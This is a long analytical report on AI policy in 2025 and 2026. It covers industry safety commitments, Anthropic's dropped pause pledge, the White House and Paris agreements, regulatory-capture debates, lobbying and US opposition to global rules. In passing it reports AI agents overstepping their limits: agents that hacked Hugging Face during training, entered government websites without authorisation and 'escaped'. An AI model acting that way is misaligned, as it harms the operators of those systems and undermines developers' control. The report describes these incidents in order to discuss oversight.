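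These scores measure disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but discloses nothing about how it does so gets a zero. Companies have some reason to keep security measures private, so the 17% is a poor guide to how easy the weights are to steal. The overall gap between OpenAI and the average is more informative, because it shows that most companies could have disclosed much more.

The number of companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled in 2025, according to an update from the International AI Safety Report (2025), a review by more than 100 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. But the experts were uncertain how well the frameworks worked in practice. They also found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts could still get past models' safeguards about half the time.

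A panel of experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators for the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. The choice of indicators reflects the institute's concern about superintelligence. The index came out before the incidents of 2026, so it measures companies' preparations rather than how they performed when their agents escaped.

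Vague wording can make a breach hard to prove. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model, and published one some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. Google replied that it was honouring them. The Seoul text requires companies to be open about how they apply their safety frameworks but sets no date for publishing test results, so both sides could defend their reading.

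### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise before Seoul. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the company committed to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever its models' capabilities outpaced the safeguards the policy required. The promise applied regardless of what competitors did.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped this commitment. Its new policy separates the safeguards it will adopt on its own from those it thinks the whole industry needs. The policy also introduced regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic would now consider delaying its own development if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

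Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic had also found that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. It doubted that one company could provide some of the strongest safeguards without help.

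Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. He worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A simpler objection is that Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, knew that a pause might help them, and withdrew the promise when a pause had become more likely.

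Anthropic's reasoning is right if its rivals would race whatever it did. But if a rival would hold back when it expected others to, a credible promise from Anthropic was useful evidence that others would, and dropping the promise made that look less likely. Anthropic says it is willing to slow down alongside other leading developers, which keeps part of that benefit, but only if somebody can verify that they are all slowing down.

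Companies have since slowed down without any rule requiring it. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). In November, Amodei confirmed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pre-training, the first large stage of training, for its next model by six weeks (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). These decisions are evidence of caution, but the companies chose when to stop and for how long, and outsiders can't tell what would make them stop again. According to the same report, many employees at both companies believe their most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and some want to stop training new ones.

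### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which consists of a page of text and a page of signatures.

The signatories committed to four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

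Developers must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the accord's text. Three of the six companies had already disclosed incidents of this kind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord covers training, the stage at which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

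The arrangement resembles how listed companies check their accounts, using internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. But accountants follow common standards, and investors can read their findings. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a weak control that works as designed could pass. The auditors report to the board committee, and the quoted commitments do not require anything to be published. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord also leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

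Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He promised that within days he would name someone to oversee it. He told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly and set standards together, but the accord doesn't give them the right to inspect one another.

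The text leaves room for a law, since it states that "it may make sense to codify these steps". But hours earlier Trump had promised that the government would not limit AI development, and he came out of the meeting praising self-regulation. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, while Amodei told reporters that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion". According to VandeHei and Allen, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement by 2 December.

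### The Paris call of November 2026

President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments and ten companies as signatories. Government.nl's version, published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and dropped the Japanese company Sakana AI. The list of priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes the word "verification", which the Canadian copy lacks. This suggests that the wording was still changing on the day.

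*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris call and the White House accord.

The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, though they decide what counts as sensitive. They also agreed to create a public repository, which could hold red-teaming methods, benchmarks and stress test results. A standard format would make models easier to compare, because developers currently describe their tests in different ways. According to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, these measures should cut through the cryptic warnings that companies give about their own models.

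Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". That covers an agent running on a company's own servers, even before release, but not downloaded copies of open-weight models. This gap matters because Mistral, Hugging Face and other signatories favour open release. The companies promised only to have these mechanisms, and did not agree on a common level of risk at which they would use them.

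The signatories of the call recognised the value of a common way to classify incidents, which a register of incidents would need, but the call does not create a register. Governments made a firmer promise to give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns without retaliation. These channels could improve compliance more than the repository, since employees are often the only people who can see that a company has broken its commitments.

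In a clause that goes further than anything in the White House accord, the signatories committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. The clause applies only where such standards exist, so it adds little to what American law already requires of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Commitment | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
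|---|---|---|
| White House, July 2023 | Published reports on models, labels on AI-generated content | Security of model weights, information shared in private |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Whether a safety framework exists | Whether a company obeys its own thresholds |
| White House, September 2026 | Whether a company names an auditor and a board committee | What the auditor finds, unless the company publishes it |
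| Paris, November 2026 | Findings in the public repository, once it exists | Whether shutdown mechanisms work |

The French group CeSIA objected that the call has no means of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators following up, "because it hasn't worked before". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* similarly questioned how much the commitments could achieve without the United States and China. The 2025 scores support a milder version of Martin-Bariteau's view, that without follow-up, promises work only for some companies and some subjects.

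### The talks on a standards body

Both agreements depend on standards that are not yet finished. In mid-September 2026, CNN reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing an industry body to write those standards, according to Scripps News. Hassabis's July essay prompted the talks, which began before Amodei called for a slowdown. One person familiar with the talks expected them to continue with or without the Trump administration.

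The government was working on its own standards at the same time, and in early July it was negotiating with developers over voluntary benchmarks, release timelines for new models and who would get access to them (Stan, 2026, *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*). The talks built on Trump's June executive order. On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to settle the terms, but the government kept its rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Developers can submit a model for review up to 30 days before release, but the public doesn't know which models qualify or what the reviewers do. Keeping the rulebook private may stop developers from preparing for the tests, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether a model met the standard.

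An industry body could publish its standards, but it needs more members than the three companies in the talks. Zuckerberg advised Trump against the idea in a phone call over the summer, according to Politico reporting cited by CNN. Without Meta, the body would lack one of the largest American developers, and its members would bear costs that Meta avoided. In July, Bessent was considering a different design, an independent regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American financial markets. Government authority would give that regulator a way to deal with companies that stay out.

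Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said in September that the company was discussing "potential concrete standards" with outside organisations and would have more to share "in the next months". Johnson was less hopeful. He said there was no consensus among the companies, and he wanted them to meet immediately and work out standards with the government. The limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November make the question of standards more urgent, because rivals would have to trust whoever measured their models.

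## Are developers seeking safety or protection from competitors?

The companies that discussed a standards body in 2026 would help write the tests their competitors must pass. Some critics conclude from this that the largest developers want rules because rules would keep smaller rivals out. Others conclude that the same developers praise regulation in public and weaken it in private. Both are accusations of regulatory capture, and the companies' conduct partly supports each.

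### Stigler's theory

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A common explanation at the time was that governments use regulation to protect the public.

George Stigler reasoned in 1971 that an industry gains less from a cash subsidy than from a rule against newcomers, because new firms rush in to share the cash. He pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. He also cited the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana allowed a load of 14,000 pounds if a truck served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't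 change the damage it does to the road, so concern for roads cannot explain the difference.

Stigler also expected industries to get less than they asked for, partly because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8%. AI bills that exempt start-ups similarly favor small firms.

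Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and an essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first weakness of his article. The economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory is more useful for AI. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) explains that rules can make drugs or banks safer and still favour large firms, which can more easily pay for drug trials or comply with banking reforms.

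Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture more broadly in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They call a policy captured if it results from industry influence and harms the public interest. This definition covers both rules that are too weak and rules that are too strict, so it fits both accusations against AI developers.

### What testing costs a large and a small developer

A safety rule can protect large firms most directly by imposing fixed costs. If a law made every developer buy the same tests and audits for $20 million a year, the expense would be negligible for Anthropic, whose revenue had reached an annual rate of $44 billion by May 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #167*. Real evaluation can cost much more. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million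 a year, to act as an evaluator.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Testing at $20 million | Testing at $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | $44 billion | 0.05% of revenue | 0.45% |
| Developer at the revenue threshold in Anthropic's framework | $500 million | 4% | 40% |
| Start-up | $50 million | 40% | 400% |

Whatever the tests cost, they would take up 880 times as large a share of the start-up's revenue as of Anthropic's. Anthropic's framework would exempt the start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on research. The company in the middle row has the strongest complaint, because it would pay the full cost of the tests as soon as it crossed the threshold. If developers instead paid 0.1% of revenue into a shared fund, Anthropic would owe $44 million and the company in the middle row would owe $500,000.

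Other safety costs grow with a company's size. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its use of computing power, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). A smaller rival with the same system would see roughly the same percentage increase. Legal liability also grows with the harm a product can do, which is why *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion piece in the conservative outlet Townhall, favors it over audits. But a small company that caused a catastrophe would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage, so liability alone gives it too little reason to be careful.

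### Knowledge, staff and the agenda

Officials who don't understand a technology ask people who do, and in AI many of those people work for the dominant firms. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how lawmakers who want to protect the public can come to depend on companies with an interest in the answer. Lawmakers struggle to hire their own experts because companies pay more. In a policy brief for the Canadian institute Mila, von Knebel warns that this could lead to "informational capture", which can happen without any official being corrupt.

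Staff who move into government can also bring their company's outlook with them, and officials who hope for a job in industry have a reason not to offend it. With AI, the argument has mostly been about outside evaluators. The American Conservative notes that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face hack, has had funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. These ties are a good reason to want more than one evaluator, but they are weak evidence that METR is lenient, since METR found that Anthropic was speeding up, which was awkward for a company that warns about speed.

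Companies can also influence which dangers governments discuss. A 2023 Tow Center analysis, cited in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they’re ushering in “risk of extinction”* (2023), found that the media gave disproportionate attention to existential risks over more ordinary problems such as inequality. A company that fears fraud lawsuits might prefer a debate about extinction, although that debate has since produced much more demanding proposals.

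### Sacks's dare

David Sacks, an investor who was President Trump's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, has most often made the accusation that AI developers seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that in October 2025 Sacks accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

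When Amodei called for pacing AI development in September 2026, Sacks replied within a day that Amodei should go ahead, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without permission. He told them to "stop pretending" that they needed relief from competition law, or needed METR to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He added that slowing down was in their own interest, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge lawsuits and customers prefer predictable models. If they did not slow down, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

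OpenAI held back its next model about two weeks later, and Anthropic postponed a training run, so both companies at least partly met his test. Sacks made the accusation again on 30 November, when Amodei published his outline for legislation. According to VandeHei and Allen, he objected this time that large companies could absorb the fixed costs, while the many small custom models that businesses use could not. But Amodei's outline covers only developers at or near the frontier, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains, so most of those small models would be exempt. The objection would be stronger against a law that lowered the threshold.

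Supporters of open-weight models complain that the government could protect closed developers from competition. Townhall's opinion piece claims that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones and will catch up unless Washington prevents it. In 2023, critics objected that the licences Altman proposed could give a few companies a monopoly, according to IT Brew. In 2026, Nvidia and Microsoft led an open letter asking the Trump administration to protect open-source AI. OpenAI signed it after a short delay and Anthropic did not, according to The AI Daily Brief.

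This complaint has some merit even if every sponsor of regulation is sincere, because open-weight developers cannot comply with an order to withdraw a model. But these developers also have money at stake. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate accusations of capture are sincere, citing as examples statements by Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta.

### Rules in public, lobbying in private

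The research on industry influence gives more support to the opposite accusation, that developers want weak rules. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and fewer worried about excessive rules that shut out newcomers. In 15 interviews, experts said that companies influenced policy by setting the agenda. They mentioned direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in ten.

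Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews record what well-placed observers believed and do not measure how much any company changed a law. They also predate the industry's calls for a slowdown. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones to keep competitors out.

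The EU's AI Act was an early chance for companies to act on their principles. The experts described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Five weeks before the report, Altman had asked the Senate to require licences, but only for much more capable systems. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but OpenAI was supporting rules for models that did not exist yet while arguing against stricter treatment of one it was already selling.

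### Positions on actual bills

American bills allow a better comparison, because a company must take a position on a specific text.

| Bill | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Opposed | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| California SB 53 (2025, now law) | Warned against it | Endorsed |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026, now law) | Endorsed | Endorsed |
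| Federal law overriding state AI laws | In favour | Against broad overriding, but circulated a draft bill that would override some state laws |

Before cautiously approving SB 1047, the toughest of the three state bills, Anthropic weakened it by requesting changes that included removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that the company endorsed SB 53 the next year because it expected powerful AI to arrive before Washington reached agreement. OpenAI warned that California risked creating the "CEQA of AI innovation", a reference to an environmental law that builders blame for endless lawsuits (Albergotti, 2025, *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*).

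Anthropic argued that SB 53 would formalise what it and other developers already did, so its endorsement is weak evidence of sacrifice. The law is still useful to the public if it stops a company from abandoning those practices later. The Illinois law went further by requiring outside audits. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* notes that it covers only the largest developers, and that their endorsements suggest they don't expect it to be onerous. A lobby group linked to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. One would expect this split whether audits mainly protected the big developers or were simply a good idea that cost investors money.

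Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico revealed in October 2026, did the most damage to the company's reputation. According to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to involve biological weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control, so fraud would not count. The Hugging Face hack caused far less harm than these thresholds require.

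Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the thresholds came from California law and that the draft would let a court stop a developer from using a dangerous model internally. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states kept an important role. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz quotes the reply at length and rejects it. He thinks the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court afterwards.

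Other readers were less severe. In Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the legal expert Charlie Bullock calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from that summer, in its rule-making and emergency powers. He points out that a company might reasonably not trust the executive branch with those powers. Anthropic had reason for distrust, since the administration had restricted its models in June. Still, the draft that congressional offices received proposed less than Amodei had in his essays.

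### Lobbying and election spending

Anthropic first registered to lobby the federal government in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year (Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023)). In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $2.11 million, OpenAI spent $1.53 million and Nvidia spent $2.15 million, each a company record, according to filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These figures add up to $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million in the headline, which comes from a watchdog group. The companies use different accounting methods, so their spending can't be compared exactly.

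Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of the year, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $2.22 million (Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026)). Older technology companies still spend more. Google, for example, regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

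The lobbying totals don't show what the companies asked for. OpenAI's filing lists safety oversight and protection from competition law for companies that share information, but gives no position on either. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the *Financial Times* that the lobbying was as much about deterring regulation as about winning government support for the industry (PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026)).

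*Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes executives who supported Trump's deregulation and then found his improvised controls on models more damaging than anything Biden had proposed. A company in that position may want a rulebook mainly because it is predictable, a motive that neither accusation covers.

Election spending is easier to interpret because the AI industry funded both sides. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which supports stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in the midterms, and Public First spent more than $63 million (NDTV Profit's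 *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*).

The biggest fight between Public First and Leading the Future was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and ran for Congress. Public First spent $15 million to help him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. He lost his primary in June. OpenAI employees then objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation. Meta withdrew $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics.

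In November, 41 of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won seats, compared with ten of the 17 Public First backed. These win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53.

Stigler's theory works best when an industry agrees on what it wants, but the AI industry spent more than $100 million on campaigns that opposed each other. Andreessen's firm invests in many young companies, which fixed costs would hurt most, so his side's spending fits Sacks's view of who bears those costs. Anthropic helped elect a legislator who had written a tougher bill than the one it wanted, although a company that only wanted friendly rules could have backed safer candidates.

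### Evidence of sincerity

Anthropic has moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect its weights and improve its alignment work. It has also transferred dozens of technical staff, many from the teams that train its models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others (Mynavi News). Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

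Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. It also points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors. The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, since a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences, but it makes the announcement on 30 November look more like publicity. Anthropic had also released new models on 22 September and 9 November, so the delay had not yet cost it any sales.

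The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

OpenAI's slowdown was earlier and in some ways more costly. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models that it meant to release (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). Anthropic saw no need to pause at the time, according to Constantin. In late September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Days later it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told NPR that the model worked more persistently but "didn't quite meet the bar" for avoiding unauthorised behaviour. Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much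 safety work to do (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). These steps fit Sacks's explanation too, because unreliable agents are bad for business.

A developer's support for a rule is better evidence of concern for safety when the rule would hurt the developer. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus about a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would slow that cycle. It would also slow Anthropic's close rivals, so Anthropic could keep its lead, but the company would give up speed that it had advertised as an advantage.

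His support for tighter export controls is a much smaller sacrifice. OpenAI also backs the three bills, which would restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The bills would reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Chinese developers. The security argument for them is serious, but they place no new safety duty on Anthropic or OpenAI.

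Amodei asked for mandatory tests in 2023, when Anthropic was a much smaller company. The writer Alberto gives this as a reason to think Amodei is mostly honest, and Albergotti concluded in 2025 that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". Amodei's early support rules out the idea that he invented his worries to sell shares, but not capture, because a sincere person can easily come to believe that what is good for his company is also safe.

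### The share listing and the statement against Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion, the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which says Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of having "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

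At least 80 prominent people signed at first, and more than 1,000 had signed within days. They included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and people who want AI development to speed up or slow down. Some had competing interests, such as Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI.

The most convincing criticism contrasts two of Anthropic's messages. The company told the public that AI which builds its own successors might escape human control, but told investors that its progress in using AI to build AI strengthened its position. The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, and Anthropic's requested changes to SB 1047 fit that description. But companies routinely ask for amendments, and some amendments improve bills.

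Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* adds that Anthropic's leaders are "roughly" the only funders of AI safety work, so researchers hesitate to criticise the company for fear of losing money or jobs. This resembles the influence over academics that ten of the interviews described. "Only" is an exaggeration, since Townhall's piece credits Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, with more than $1 billion for AI safety advocacy. But his investment connects him to the company too. The problem will grow, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

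The listing also changes Anthropic's incentives. Its shareholders gain if rules hold back competitors and lose if rules hold back Anthropic, and its managers will hear from them every quarter.

### Judging a rule whoever proposed it

The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to describe an alliance of sincere and self-interested supporters of a rule. Baptists wanted bans on alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted them because they sold alcohol illegally. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, notes that such alliances need not be cynical. Anthropic may be both bootlegger and Baptist. Since nobody can settle what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, really wants, looking for signs of regulatory capture in the rule itself is more productive.

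A captured rule would probably make small firms pay a much larger share of their revenue than large ones, without a safety reason for the difference. It would let developers choose and pay the people who judge them. It would also override stronger state laws or shield companies from lawsuits, and it would set the threshold for intervention above the worst incidents so far.

Anthropic's October draft does badly on two of these points, because it would have overridden some state laws and its threshold was far above the Hugging Face hack. It does better on the others, because it would have kept liability under state common law and was aimed at the largest developers. Anthropic was also still looking for ways to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. Amodei's November outline improves on the draft by letting states go further and by having government agencies or testers they license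 run the tests. Nearly all of these judgements would be the same if a university had made the proposals.

The absence of a rule can also be a result of regulatory capture, if companies have paid to prevent one. By this standard, the September accord at the White House looks worse than Anthropic's draft, because the accord's six signatories police themselves and face no penalty for breaking their promises.

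Other signs would appear only after a law took effect. One warning sign would be that no new company reached the frontier for years, just as no new trunk airline entered the market under the Civil Aeronautics Board. But the cost of chips could also keep new companies out, so a better test would be whether the regulator ever blocked a model from one of the companies that had asked for the law.

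## Why does the United States resist binding global rules?

The United States imposes rules that reach across borders, but it wants to write them itself and stay free to change them. In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic, which had asked for regulation, to take its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Three months later, American officials told the United Nations that they would accept no global authority over AI.

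### The administration's position

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. He repeated President Trump's rejection of any "globalist scheme of control" for "superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He was using the word to mean AI in general. Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and that US documents would call it "super intelligence" from then on.

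Kratsios accepts international talks, but Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quotes his warning that they must not "drift towards global governance". He told other governments to regulate for their own people, as America's elected representatives would for theirs. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that he had also rejected global governance of AI at the Council a year earlier, so he held this position both before and after the Hugging Face hack.

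Trump sounds more ambivalent. At the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said the technology had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", according to VOA. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and China's president had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. At home, Trump wants the Justice Department to oversee AI. He promised the UN that law enforcement would "rein things in if we have to", according to RedState's *Trump* (2026). Prosecutors mostly act after someone has broken the law, whereas the rules Amodei and Hassabis propose are meant to work before a model does harm.

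### The reasons behind it

Trump's main reason for resisting binding rules is competition with China. He told the UN that whoever wins in AI simply wins, and that America was far ahead. In terms of the race game, he believes the prize is very large and the harm small. He mocked warnings that AI could kill everyone, and *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that he likened the people who give them to those who warn about global warming, which he falsely calls a hoax. But past predictions about the climate are not evidence about the dangers of AI. A government that believes the prize is very large and the harm small would race whatever its rival did, and so would refuse binding rules.

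To support the claim that the United States leads China in AI, RedState, a conservative outlet, counts at least 4,767 American data centres against 376 Chinese ones that support AI. This count is a poor measure because it ignores the data centres' size and the chips inside them. A large lead would also weaken the case against a deal, since the country in front can slow down a little without falling behind.

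The administration also distrusts international bodies. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for an "atmosphere of fear" and argued that preoccupation with risk becomes an excuse to centralise power, according to New India Abroad. He thought safety rules made "tyrannical control" through AI more likely. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, a sympathetic commentary on his 2025 speech, treats the issue as one of sovereignty.

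The United States faces little legal risk from global rules, because a treaty binds only the states that join it and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution. But Kratsios's worry about drift is reasonable, because voluntary standards gain force when foreign regulators adopt them, and the EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe.

Kratsios also argued in New Delhi that a focus on speculative risks entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. David Sacks makes a similar argument about American rules. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios traces the change of emphasis to Vice President JD Vance, who turned the conversation from safety to opportunity at the 2025 Paris summit.

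The administration's alternative is the American AI Exports Program. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes it as a way for other countries to build on American technology while keeping sensitive data at home. The programme serves American companies, but a country that wants AI for its hospitals may well prefer it to another declaration. However, it depends on buyers trusting that Washington won't cut off their access.

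### The executive order of June 2026

Trump nearly rejected even a voluntary review of new models. He was due to sign an order for the review on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Technology billionaires had lobbied him against the order. He explained that America was leading China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that" (Fortune, 2026).

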